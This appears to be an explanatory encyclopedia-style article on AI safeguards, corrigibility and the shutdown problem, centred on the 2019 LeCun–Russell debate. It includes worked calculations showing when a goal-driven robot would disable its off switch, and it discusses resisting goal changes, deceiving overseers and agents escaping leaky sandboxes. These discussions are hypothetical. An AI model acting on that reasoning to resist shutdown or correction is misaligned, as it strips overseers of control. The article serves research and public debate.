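# Are safeguards for advanced AI easy to build? The dispute over off switches, containment and corrigibility

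## Safeguards, goals and corrigibility: the background

In artificial intelligence, a safeguard is any measure that keeps a machine from doing harm or lets people stop it. Examples include an off switch, a computer with no network connection, a rule in a program's objective, and a second program that watches the first. The dispute is about machines capable enough to make plans that take an off switch into account. Some researchers regard the safety of such machines as ordinary engineering, to be done as the machines improve. Others hold that an agent with a goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off, and that no one yet knows how to build a useful agent without that reason. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell argued the point in public in 2019, but the question was first raised before either of them was born.

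### Containment and motivational safeguards

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided safeguards into capability control, which limits what a machine can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it tries to do. Plainer names for the two are containment and motivational safeguards.

Dog owners use both kinds of safeguard. A garden fence is containment, and it works whatever the dog wants to do, provided the dog can't jump it or dig under it. Training the dog to stay put when the gate is open is a motivational safeguard, which needs no fence but fails if the dog hasn't learned to stay. With software, running a program on an isolated computer is containment, while training a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions is motivational.

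Containment works only if the barrier can withstand the machine's abilities, so a barrier that holds today may not hold a more capable machine. Containment also makes a machine less useful by cutting it off from the world. Motivational safeguards don't depend on a barrier, but people have to get them right and can't test them the way they would test a barrier. Bostrom, who was writing about machines far beyond human ability, recommended containment only as a supplement to motivational safeguards.

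An off switch is a form of containment, since it acts on the machine from outside. But whether a capable machine leaves the switch alone depends on its motivation, and much of the dispute comes from this overlap between containment and motivation.

### Turing, Wiener and Good

The mathematician Alan Turing mentioned switching machines off in a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. The talk was one of five by British computing pioneers. Jones (2004) reconstructed the series from the surviving transcripts in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*. The physicist Douglas Hartree had opened the series ten days earlier by assuring listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Turing agreed that a machine does only what people order it to do, but he denied that the people giving the orders must know what the results will be.

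Turing said that machines might come to think better than people do, and that even if people could keep them subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", humanity would feel greatly humbled. He mentioned the switch briefly, as a concession, and didn't argue that it would work or that it would fail. In another lecture of about the same date, he went further and said that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Scholars still disagree about how much of this he meant as a joke.

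In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), attacked the belief that people can always interfere with a machine because they made it. One of his examples was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing machines score each possible move using fixed weights for factors such as pieces gained and mobility. A learning machine also reviews past games and resets the weights to fit the ones it won. Wiener reported that such a machine could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction. He concluded that it had escaped its maker's "completely effective control".

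He worried that if a machine works faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the operators to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot sense where his limbs are. He also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

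The owner of the bottle factory has a working off switch and meets no resistance from the machine, but he doesn't use the switch. This failure requires only a fast machine with a badly chosen target, which makes it different from an agent guarding its own switch. Wiener came closer to the later argument when he wrote about slavery. Slaveholders wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, and he thought the two were not completely compatible. His evidence was the clever Greek slave who ended up running the affairs of a less intelligent Roman master. The example is suggestive, but a Greek slave had human wants before anyone gave him a task, and it's an open question whether a machine would have anything comparable.

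The statistician I. J. Good hoped that giving machines the right goals would make them safe. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted an "explosion" once machines could design better machines. He thought it might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race, and wrote that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In a 1965 paper, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any man. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Writers who quote the line usually drop the proviso, as Gizmodo pointed out. They also tend to leave out the paper's first sentence, in which Good wrote that human survival depends on building such a machine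 early.

Good's proviso requires a machine docile enough to *explain* how people could control it, which is a stronger condition than being docile enough for people to control. Because the method of containment would come from the machine itself, somebody would have to make the machine cooperative before they had that method.

### Goals as numbers

To argue about whether a goal produces resistance, one first has to say what a goal is. Most of the theory borrows its answer from economics, where John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set it out in 1944. A utility function gives each outcome a number. An expected-utility maximiser takes each action open to it, multiplies the number of every possible outcome by that outcome's probability, adds up the results, and picks the action with the highest total:

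expected utility of action a = Σ p(outcome | a) × U(outcome)

Suppose a delivery robot has a utility function that assigns 10 to a parcel that arrives on time, 4 to a late one and 0 to a lost one. It can send the parcel by drone, which arrives on time in 80% of cases and crashes in the other 20%, or by van, which arrives on time in half of cases and late in the other half.

- Drone: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8
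- Van: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7

The robot sends the drone. An owner who hates losing parcels might be dismayed, but the problem is the numbers the owner assigned. If the owner had given a late parcel 7 instead of 4, the van would have scored 8.5 and the robot would have chosen it. Only the relative sizes of the numbers affect the choice, so if the owner doubles all the original numbers and adds 5 to each, the totals become 21 and 19 and the robot still picks the drone.

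When theorists write that such an agent "wants" or "prefers" something, they mean only that the thing leads to a higher total, whether or not the agent feels anything. This robot's utility function has no term for an off switch, so being switched off affects the total only through its effect on parcels.

Agents usually act many times, and the standard model for this is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each next state, and a reward for each step. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might consist of its position, its battery level and which rooms are dirty; the actions are moving, cleaning and docking; and the reward might be 1 for each room it cleans. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy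 is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Modellers often give later rewards less weight. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 two steps away is worth 0.81 now. They can represent shutdown as a state that no action leads out of.

### Written goals and trained dispositions

In both of these models, a programmer explicitly writes down the agent's goal as utilities or rewards, and the agent maximises exactly those. Developers of modern AI systems don't give them goals this way.

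A neural network is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. Developers typically start with random weights, and a training procedure then adjusts them a little at a time to improve a score. For a language model, the score at first measures how well the network predicts the next piece of a text. In later stages it may measure how highly people rate the model's answers or whether its solutions pass a test. Developers choose the score, but they don't write the weights, and they can't find a line of code in the finished network that states its goal.

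They also can't tell from a network's training score what goal it has learned. A dog given biscuits for coming when called may have learned to come when called, or to come when it smells biscuits. The owner can't tell which until they call the dog without biscuits. In the same way, networks with different dispositions can get the same score in training and behave differently later. Wiener's checkers program was partly designed and partly learned, since people chose the factors it considered and experience set their weights.

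If engineers write the goals of advanced machines, they may hope to write safe ones, but any theorem about utility maximisers applies directly to those machines. If dispositions instead emerge from training, such a theorem applies only as far as the trained network behaves like a maximiser, which people have to test. But the engineers also cannot simply insert a rule about the off switch. They can train the network towards the rule and then test whether it complies. A network that learns from human writing might learn deference to instructions, and might also learn a great deal about creatures that try to stay alive.

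### Corrigibility

The makers of a machine will probably get something wrong and want to fix it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) starts from that expectation, arguing that programmers are unlikely to specify a complex goal perfectly at the first attempt. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation devoted to the safety of advanced AI, wrote the paper with Stuart Armstrong, who was at Oxford. They cited a 2002 case in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. One of the solutions met the specification in a way nobody had intended, by turning the circuit board's tracks into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

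An agent is corrigible, on their definition, if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction. They listed four requirements as a minimum:

1. The agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least to notify the programmers of the breakage.
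4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself. Any new agents that it creates must be corrigible too.

The first requirement would be a weak safeguard on its own. The delivery robot could accept every press of its button and still conceal the crashed drones, so that nobody saw a reason to press it. It could notice a loose wire behind the button and carry on delivering parcels. Or it could hand the work to a second robot that has no button at all. The other three requirements rule out these behaviors.

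A corrigible machine may have a bad goal and do damage until somebody notices, as long as correction then works. A machine that refuses all correction is incorrigible even if its goals are excellent, and if its makers were mistaken about those goals, they cannot fix them.

Corrigibility is also a matter of motivation. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that never has an incentive to resist, rather than one that has the incentive but meets an obstacle. If a toaster design is going to burn the bread, they wrote, the next step is not to add a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. In the terms used above, a machine that would resist if it could is merely contained. They considered a failure to produce corrigible agents sufficient reason to give up on a project. The strength of that position depends on how capable the project's machine is, and they granted that programmers could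 simply stop and modify the AI systems of their day.

### Why shutdown became the test case

Shutdown is easier to express mathematically than words such as "manipulate" and "assist". Soares and colleagues chose it because it is a crude form of correction that raises the difficulties of corrigibility on a small scale. The shutdown problem is to design a useful agent that shuts down when told to and neither prevents nor causes the order. The agent must be useful because a machine that never does anything would otherwise meet the requirements trivially. It must not cause the order because an agent that gained from being shut down might do harm on purpose to make its programmers press the button.

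The 2015 paper's model has only three steps. First, the agent acts. Next, the programmers either press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Then the agent acts again. The model is small enough that a researcher can prove that a proposed safeguard fails. The paper proves, for example, that rewarding the agent for shutting down fails if the reward is too low or too high.

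Any competent programmer can make a simple program halt at the press of a button. "Corrigibility" argues that the problem arises when an agent is autonomous and intelligent enough to consider other options, such as disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, talking the programmers out of pressing it, or building new agents without buttons. The paper also claims that almost any utility function would give such an agent a reason to take those options seriously, because it can score higher by continuing to operate, as a delivery robot can by staying on to deliver more parcels.

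Shutdown is also practical to study, because checking whether a running system stopped when ordered to is far easier than establishing whether it has deceived anyone. But this simplicity is partly artificial. Soares and colleagues did not expect to attach literal buttons to real agents, and their model assumes that the programmers can specify what a safe shutdown consists of, which they themselves called unrealistic. The assumption matters because stopping can be dangerous. An autopilot that switches off halfway through a landing has obeyed the order but may have killed everyone on board.

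## The case that safeguards are easy to build

Yann LeCun sees problems like these as ordinary engineering. He thinks a machine that fought its makers would be badly designed, and he doesn't expect competent people to build one. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. In 2019, when he worked at Facebook, he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador wrote a short opinion piece for Scientific American. LeCun posted it on Facebook, where Stuart Russell, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and others argued with him in the comments. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (Pace, 2019) reproduces the thread, which contains most of the case for easy safeguards.

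### Intelligence without ambition

Zador and LeCun (2019), in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They defined intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, which means the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. In animals it came from natural selection, which built the urge to survive and reproduce into even the simplest nervous systems. Our primate ancestors also used their intelligence to gain rank, so people find it hard to picture an intelligent creature without ambition. AI systems never went through natural selection and had no need to evolve a survival instinct, so their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

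Zador and LeCun drew their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Males of both species do fight over females, which led Zador and LeCun to tie dominance-seeking to testosterone more than to intelligence. These examples are a fair reply to the claim that intelligence brings ambition with it. But an orangutan with no interest in rank will still run from a tiger, and a machine that guards its off switch is closer to protecting itself than to seeking dominance.

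The psychologist Steven Pinker had already made the point about ambition in a passage in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016). He accused the pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Russell didn't dispute this, but replied in the thread that the behaviour he feared had nothing to do with emotions of survival or power.

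The philosopher Maarten Boudry has since adapted the argument to language models. In *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that people use the word "goal" for two different things. An evolved creature has drives that persist across situations and a deep impulse to preserve itself, whereas a program has a narrow target that depends on its context and involves no self. Boudry traces selfishness to a feedback loop. A gene that gives a moth deceptive wing markings spreads if the markings work, so the gene benefits from the deception, but a chatbot in use gains no descendants by misleading a customer. Boudry therefore concludes that chatbots only appear to deceive, much as a chatbot that professes undying love only appears to be in love.

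Boudry's loop is a good reason to doubt that chatbots have acquired an animal's selfishness. But it covers systems already in use, and during training a network does keep whatever behaviour earns a high score. Even if a machine dodges the off switch only because it is imitating a person, its owner has still failed to turn it off, and Boudry concedes that such imitation can be worrying enough. He also endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, because he thinks enough generations of copying and competition in the wild could produce real drives.

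### Five replies about a coffee robot

None of this answers the claim that a machine might protect itself for the sake of some other goal. Elliot Olds, one of the commenters in Pace's record, put that claim to LeCun directly: an AI with the goal of making as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown, because shutdown would stop it making money. Russell gave the same argument a mathematical form, with a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. LeCun's answer had five parts:

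1. Once the robot has brought the coffee, its drive to preserve itself disappears, and people can turn it off.
2. Someone would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. Someone would have to be "rather incompetent" to leave out a mechanism for adding new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour appears.
4. Physics limits even the most intelligent machine, whose size and needs leave it open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
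5. A second machine, designed solely to neutralise the first, will win every time if it has similar computing resources, because specialised machines always beat general ones.

LeCun later called this a partial list of "escalating solutions", and it is most persuasive when read that way, because no single item has to be perfect. If each of the five failed one time in ten, and the failures were independent, all five would fail together one time in 100,000. But the failures may not be independent. A machine able to find a loophole in its safeguard terms may also be able to fool the machine that polices it, and the chance of all five failing could then be much nearer to one in ten. Bengio suspected that the dispute was partly about how much risk to accept, and that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of fixing the problem while Russell would not accept the remaining risk.

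LeCun's first point is correct once a task is finished. In a Markov decision process where the only reward is for delivering the coffee, staying on and shutting down are worth the same after the delivery. Before the delivery, staying on is worth more, and that is when the owner is most likely to want to switch the robot off, for example because it is about to cause harm. Many useful jobs, such as balancing a power grid, never end.

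The case therefore depends more on the second point. A safeguard term is an extra entry in the utility function. For the delivery robot, an on-time parcel is worth 10 and sending the van scores 7. Suppose the robot could also ride along a crowded pavement, which always delivers on time but has a 1% chance of injuring somebody. Without a safeguard term, the pavement scores 10 and the robot takes it. If the owner subtracts 1,000 for an injury, the pavement scores 10 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 0, and the robot sends the van.

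LeCun claimed that the behaviours Russell feared are "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective". He also wrote that designing a good objective is hard, and that humanity has struggled with it for millennia. Zador agreed that aligning a machine's values with people's is an unsolved problem. These statements are consistent because a safeguard of this sort can be crude. It has to exclude a few terrible outcomes and needn't rank the rest. Writing down everything that people value would mean settling thousands of questions, such as how much a late parcel matters compared with a noisy street. But the owner of a robot only has to put a very large penalty on killing to stop it from killing the person who reaches for its switch.

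Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher in the thread, thought it would be odd to build a robot able to kill people without also giving it priorities that put a human life above a cup of coffee. She added that alignment was "of course" not easy. Richard Mallah objected that there are too many such caveats to add by hand, and that commercial pressure would push companies to sell the machines before they had added them all.

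The last two points concern containment rather than the machine's motives. LeCun's policing machine has attracted the most imitators. Zador proposed "protector robots" that would stop other robots from killing people, and Boudry expects to need "docile and fully domesticated AIs to hunt down the feral ones". Russell called the idea terrifying and suggested that the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, would approve. LeCun replied that he meant something closer to a police force than an army, with jurisdiction only over AI systems.

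The claim that specialised machines always beat general ones is plausible for a job like chess, where a $30 gadget can beat most of us, as LeCun remarks in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). But catching a rogue machine isn't obviously that kind of job. The rogue might try fraud one day and a software exploit the next, and a policing machine that could anticipate all such tactics would need fairly general abilities. Its makers would then have to keep the policing machine safe too.

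Bengio raised a more technical doubt about LeCun's suggestion that if people can build an AI that can foil their attempts to set its objective, they can build an equally powerful AI to set the objective for them. LeCun compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which developers train two neural networks against each other. The generator produces fake pictures, for example, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. The discriminator's output serves as the generator's objective. Bengio answered that networks trained to judge others in this way tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning while the generator continues, the generator typically settles on a single kind of output that the discriminator accepts. A supervising AI would therefore have to keep learning as fast as the AI it supervised. Bengio didn't think this was hopeless, but he thought it needed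 a lot more research.

### Brakes, laws and firmware

LeCun said that worrying about AI without safeguards is a bit like worrying about cars without brakes. He agreed that such cars would kill people, but asked, "why would we be so stupid as to not include brakes?" He expected mistakes, as with early jetliners that lost their wings and early cars that had no seat belts. He still makes similar arguments. At the VivaTech conference in Paris, he pointed out that email had brought spam and scams and that people had fixed those too, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft if people set proper safety standards, according to Park Ji-eun (2026) of the Korean outlet iNews24. He also told Manyika that automatic emergency braking, which relies on the type of neural network he helped to invent, had cut frontal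 collisions by 40% in Europe.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argue in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that AI is controllable, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that it's a technology like any other.

Cars and jets have an impressive safety record, but engineers achieved it by studying crashes, and that method works only if people survive to study them. In Pace's record, LeCun answers that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell replied with the example of climate change, since nobody set up fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity. Brakes can wear out, but a safeguard on an agent can also fail because the agent looks for a way to disable it.

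LeCun's comparison with law includes agents that look for loopholes. He wrote that people have been correcting one another's values for thousands of years. Parents teach children how to behave, and laws penalize theft so that people who would gain by stealing have a reason not to. Governments do the same to corporations, which LeCun described as superhuman and superintelligent entities that already exist among us. He admitted that correcting corporations and governments "occasionally fails", and considered this a more immediate existential threat than AI. If the best precedent for controlling superhuman agents sometimes fails on that scale, it can't show that control is easy.

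LeCun thought that machines would be much easier to control than corporations, and this may be his best argument. Laws can punish theft or corporate misconduct, but they can't remove a thief's desire to steal or a company's interest in profit. With machines, LeCun wrote, "we will be able to directly modify their intrinsic objective function", and if necessary their firmware. He also wanted part of the objective to be trainable, so that the people handling a machine could teach it to behave without rewriting its code. He cited Facebook as an organisation that had changed an objective after seeing its effects, since it had stopped maximising clicks some years earlier. Russell thought the same episode supported his own side.

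Near the end of the thread, LeCun listed points he thought he and Russell could agree on. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update a system's objectives, and must do so whenever bad effects emerge. It should also be easy to train minor aspects of those objectives through simple interaction, as with children. He thought they might disagree about the risk of accidentally building powerful systems with objectives that were badly designed and "(somehow) un-modifiable".

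"Corrigibility," a 2015 paper by Soares and his colleagues, addresses that "somehow." An agent that scores future outcomes by its present objective will usually expect a lower score if somebody changes the objective, so it has a reason to prevent the change. The paper considers a machine that anticipates the kind of fix LeCun was picturing, in which an engineer opens the machine and edits a line.

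Changing a present-day neural network is also less direct than LeCun suggests. The network has no written goal to edit, so developers have to retrain it and test whether its behaviour has changed.

### Objective-driven AI

LeCun would rather build a different kind of machine, which he calls objective-driven AI. His slides for *A Path to AI* (LeCun, 2017) already outlined this approach, dividing a machine's objective into a hardwired, immutable part and a trainable part. In slides from January 2024, LeCun (2024) called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". Fine-tuning is extra training that adjusts a network's behaviour after its main training.

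The central component is a world model, a network that takes the present state of the world and a possible action, and predicts the state that would follow. To plan, the machine uses the world model to predict where different sequences of actions lead, then picks one that achieves its objective. Guardrails restrict which sequences it can pick. The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts* lists some that LeCun proposed in 2025, including rules against running people over and against swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife. A kitchen robot built this way would predict that a certain movement takes the knife through the spot where the cook is standing, and would choose another.

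The advantage over fine-tuning is that the machine applies the rule while making each plan, including plans nobody foresaw. LeCun complained to Manyika that developers can fine-tune a language model for common questions, but there is always a long tail of others on which it may suddenly produce nonsense. In a lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that almost none of today's agentic systems, which take actions in the world, can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous". So the best-known sceptic about AI takeover doesn't think present designs are good, though he said in Seoul that fine-tuning can keep language models from giving dangerous answers.

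LeCun's list of guardrails mixes easy items with hard ones. A programmer could express the knife rule in distances and speeds, but nobody knows how to express subservience to humans or empathy in terms a planner could check. The rules also protect people only as far as the world model predicts correctly. A robot that fails to foresee the cook stepping sideways will break the knife rule without having planned to. Machines of this design with anything like human intelligence don't exist yet. LeCun told his audience at Brown that within five years people might, at the very best, be convinced that they were on a good path to one.

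His list was a response to Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with him and Bengio but is far more worried. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Hinton argued that people won't be able to keep machines subservient once the machines are more intelligent than they are. He knew of only one case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, a baby controlling its mother, so he proposed giving AI maternal instincts. Entrepreneur reported that he didn't know how to do this technically. In a post quoted in TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*, LeCun wrote that Hinton was "basically proposing a simplified version" of LeCun's own idea. LeCun wanted to hardwire AI systems so that they can act only to complete the objectives people give them, subject to guardrails. He compared these built-in objectives to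 the instincts that evolution gave animals, including the one that makes parents care for their young.

LeCun's and Hinton's proposals are less alike than LeCun suggested. LeCun expects people to direct AI systems as a professor directs research assistants, even assistants cleverer than the professor, and told Manyika that "we will still be their boss". Hinton thinks people can't remain the boss. In remarks quoted by Palmer, he said most of the AI mothers would choose to keep their maternal instinct because they wouldn't want people to die. This is reassuring if the developers got the instinct right, but if they got it slightly wrong, they would have a machine that cares about people in some distorted way and isn't corrigible, because it won't let anyone fix it.

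Bengio, who had tried to mediate in 2019, has moved further from LeCun since then. He now wants to build what he calls a Scientist AI, which would give truthful answers about the world and have no goals of its own. According to Fortune (2026), he reasons that a system without goals would be far less prone to hidden agendas and strategic deception. LeCun accepts goals and relies on guardrails to make them safe, whereas Bengio thinks it's safer to leave the goals out. He would have less reason to take this approach if guardrails were easy to build.

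### The premise that no machine was autonomous

In 2019 LeCun was also unworried because the machines under discussion didn't exist. He wrote in Pace's record that "essentially no AI system today is autonomous". Developers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, and it then carried out its task without referring to that objective, so it could not depart from its original behaviour on its own. Until somebody had at least the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine, he thought, the participants were "arguing about the sex of angels". His position was reasonable at the time, and The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) supported it with a remark by Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis that robots then struggled to turn doorknobs.

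In July 2026, OpenAI agents autonomously hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun called this and other recent incidents "totally preventable". He said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked them to do, and the sandboxes that should have confined them were "leaky and horribly designed". A sandbox is an isolated environment for running a program, so this was a failure of containment. He added that many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity.

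Part of the 2019 argument still holds. A language model in use doesn't try to raise the score its developers trained it on, and LeCun could still say that these agents aren't driven by an objective in his sense. But they took actions that their developers hadn't foreseen and didn't want, which he had said AI systems had no way of doing.

LeCun's explanation of the hack may well be correct, but it is hard to reconcile with his second point from 2019. If the sandboxes were horribly designed, one of the world's leading AI companies ran capable agents behind them, and LeCun had supposed that nobody clever enough to build such machines would be that careless. His remark that the agents did as they were told doesn't help his case much either, since Russell's coffee robot also does exactly what it's told.

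In a separate argument, LeCun said at Sciences Po in Paris in September 2026 that language models are very limited and "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence (translated from Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”*, 2026). He may be right, but the limits of language models don't make a more capable machine easy to control. LeCun also told Manyika he had no doubt that machines will at some point match human intelligence in every domain, so his safeguards have to work on those machines.

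### Three meanings of "easy"

People who call AI safeguards easy may mean that the safeguards are easy to write down, that they're easy to keep working against a capable agent, or that people are certain to install them. These are separate claims, just as a bicycle lock can be easy to buy but fail against a thief with the right tools, or be left at home by its owner.

LeCun's phrase "simple terms in the objective" means that the terms are simple to write down. That claim is well supported for the knife rule and the penalty for injuring pedestrians, where the programmer can say what counts as a violation. A rule against interfering with the off switch is harder to write than it looks, because it has to cover talking the owner out of pressing the switch as well as cutting the wire. The 2015 paper's result about shutdown rewards that are too low or too high also suggests that short rules can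 go wrong.

The case relies on the policing machine and the agent's physical vulnerability to keep safeguards working against a capable agent. The comparison with brakes doesn't apply here, because brakes have no opponent. LeCun has a good reply, which is that a properly written objective removes the opponent. A robot with no reason to get round its safeguards won't test them, so they needn't be very strong. But then the second kind of ease depends on the first, because the objective has to be right before anyone can rely on weak safeguards.

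Whether people will install the safeguards depends on companies and governments. LeCun appealed to common sense, arguing that nobody would be stupid enough to leave them out. Bengio replied in the thread that "humans can easily do stupid things", or, more likely, greedy ones. The leaky sandboxes support Bengio, although LeCun can fairly say that a company which has been embarrassed once will build a better sandbox.

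Researchers still disagree about whether having a goal is enough to give a machine reason to resist correction, and whether adding a simple term to its objective can remove that reason while keeping the machine useful. It's also unclear how closely trained networks resemble the maximisers in these arguments. If their goals do turn out to be bad, someone still has to find out whether containment works and whether people in a hurry will bother to use it.

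## The case that an agent with a goal resists correction

A machine with a goal has a reason to stay switched on, even without a survival instinct, if it can't pursue that goal while it's off. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, starting from the economists' model of a rational agent. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) lists the four drives he expected almost any efficient goal-directed system to develop. Such a system would try to make itself more efficient, protect its goal from changes, acquire resources, and stop people from destroying it or shutting it down. Nobody would have to program these drives in. For example, a chess program whose only goal is to win has a reason to stay on during the game, because it can't win once it's off.

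In 2012 Bostrom turned this into the thesis of instrumental convergence. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with another goal, and the thesis is that the same instrumental goals are useful for very different final goals. The philosopher David Thorstad pointed out in *What power seeking theorems do not show* that Bostrom's wording contains two claims. The first is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals and situations. From this Bostrom inferred the second, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. The inference needs some care, because an agent may not pursue something useful if it is hard to get. Speaking Mandarin, for example, would help people in many careers, but most of them never learn it because it takes years.

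Appeals to evolution, such as Zador and LeCun's, don't answer this thesis, but Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, took a stronger version of the objection seriously. Developers can deliberately try to create agents that don't seek power, which evolution did not do, and he allowed that succeeding might not be very hard.

### The coffee robot

In the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell described a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some chance, however small, that a person will switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell wrote that the robot will necessarily press the button, and called this "a simple mathematical observation".

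An example with invented numbers shows what the observation depends on. Suppose a delivery is worth 1, and there's a 2% chance that the owner switches the robot off on the way. The robot can disable its own off switch, an option that replaces Russell's lethal button. Doing so takes a little time, which reduces its chance of delivering by 0.5%.

- Leave the switch alone: 0.98 × 1 = 0.98
- Disable the switch: 0.995 × 1 = 0.995

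The robot disables the switch even though it gains only 0.015 of a coffee, because a maximiser picks the option with the higher number, however small the difference.

Zador replied that a robot that attacks people takes a considerable risk, because they will retaliate. The same argument applies to a robot that tampers with its off switch. If there's a 5% chance that the owner notices and stops the robot by other means, disabling the switch is worth 0.995 × 0.95, or about 0.945. That is less than the 0.98 for leaving the switch alone, so the robot doesn't disable it. With these numbers, a risk of retaliation above about 1.5% would deter the robot.

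Russell complained that Zador had changed the problem, which he compared to denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. Zador preferred to compare the problem to finding an X and a Y that add up to 4. He wrote that the killer robot is like answering 642 and −638, which is a solution but not a natural one.

Both were right about the robot they described. Russell's robot "necessarily" presses the button because his model includes no penalty for pressing it. In general, whether a robot resists depends on what it can do and what it would lose under each option. Owners can therefore discourage tampering if they can penalize it enough. But the threat of retaliation deters a robot only while people are able to retaliate, and a robot that could disable its switch unnoticed would be back at 0.995. Zador also considered an all-powerful robot. He thought it would have endless alternatives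 to killing people, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he was trying to avoid.

LeCun added that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones. He's right in the coffee example, where the robot would trade its interest in the switch for a fiftieth of a coffee. But the strength of an instrumental goal comes from what depends on it, and much more than one coffee can depend on a switch.

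### Tasks that end and tasks that don't

LeCun also argued that the robot's drive to preserve itself disappears once it has brought the coffee. To see how much this matters, suppose the robot must bring one coffee a day for a fixed number of days. Each day, the owner has a 2% chance of switching it off for good before the delivery. If the robot disables the switch on the first morning, it runs the 5% risk of retaliation once, and after that nobody can stop it.

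| Length of the job | Expected coffees, switch left alone | Expected coffees, switch disabled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.98 | 0.945 |
| 4 days | 3.80 | 3.80 (slightly less) |
| 5 days | 4.71 | 4.75 |
| 100 days | 42.5 | 95.0 |
| 1,000 days | 49.0 | 950 |

The robot leaves the switch alone if the job lasts up to four days and disables it if the job is longer. A 2% chance each day of being switched off hardly matters for a single coffee, but over a thousand days the owner will almost certainly switch the robot off at some point.

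LeCun's point is stronger than it first appears for short tasks. If tampering carries a modest risk, the robot has no reason to resist even before it has delivered the coffee. The point fails for long tasks, because the same risk is tiny compared with what the robot could lose.

The length of the job matters only if the robot gives weight to the distant future. If each day's coffee counts half as much as the previous day's, a job that never ends is worth 1.92 if the robot leaves the switch alone and 1.90 if it disables it, so the robot leaves it alone. Discounting the future this heavily is therefore a partial safeguard, but few people would want it in a machine that runs a power grid. The robot itself also has to count the task as finished. A robot that maximises the probability that the coffee has arrived might have a reason to stay on and check that the cup is still there.

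### Resistance to a change of goal

An owner would often rather correct a machine than switch it off. The standard example of why a machine might resist correction is an agent whose goal is to maximise the number of paperclips in the world. Tarsney (2025) writes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that if somebody rewrote the agent to minimise paperclips, there would probably be fewer of them. Preventing the rewrite therefore serves the agent's current goal.

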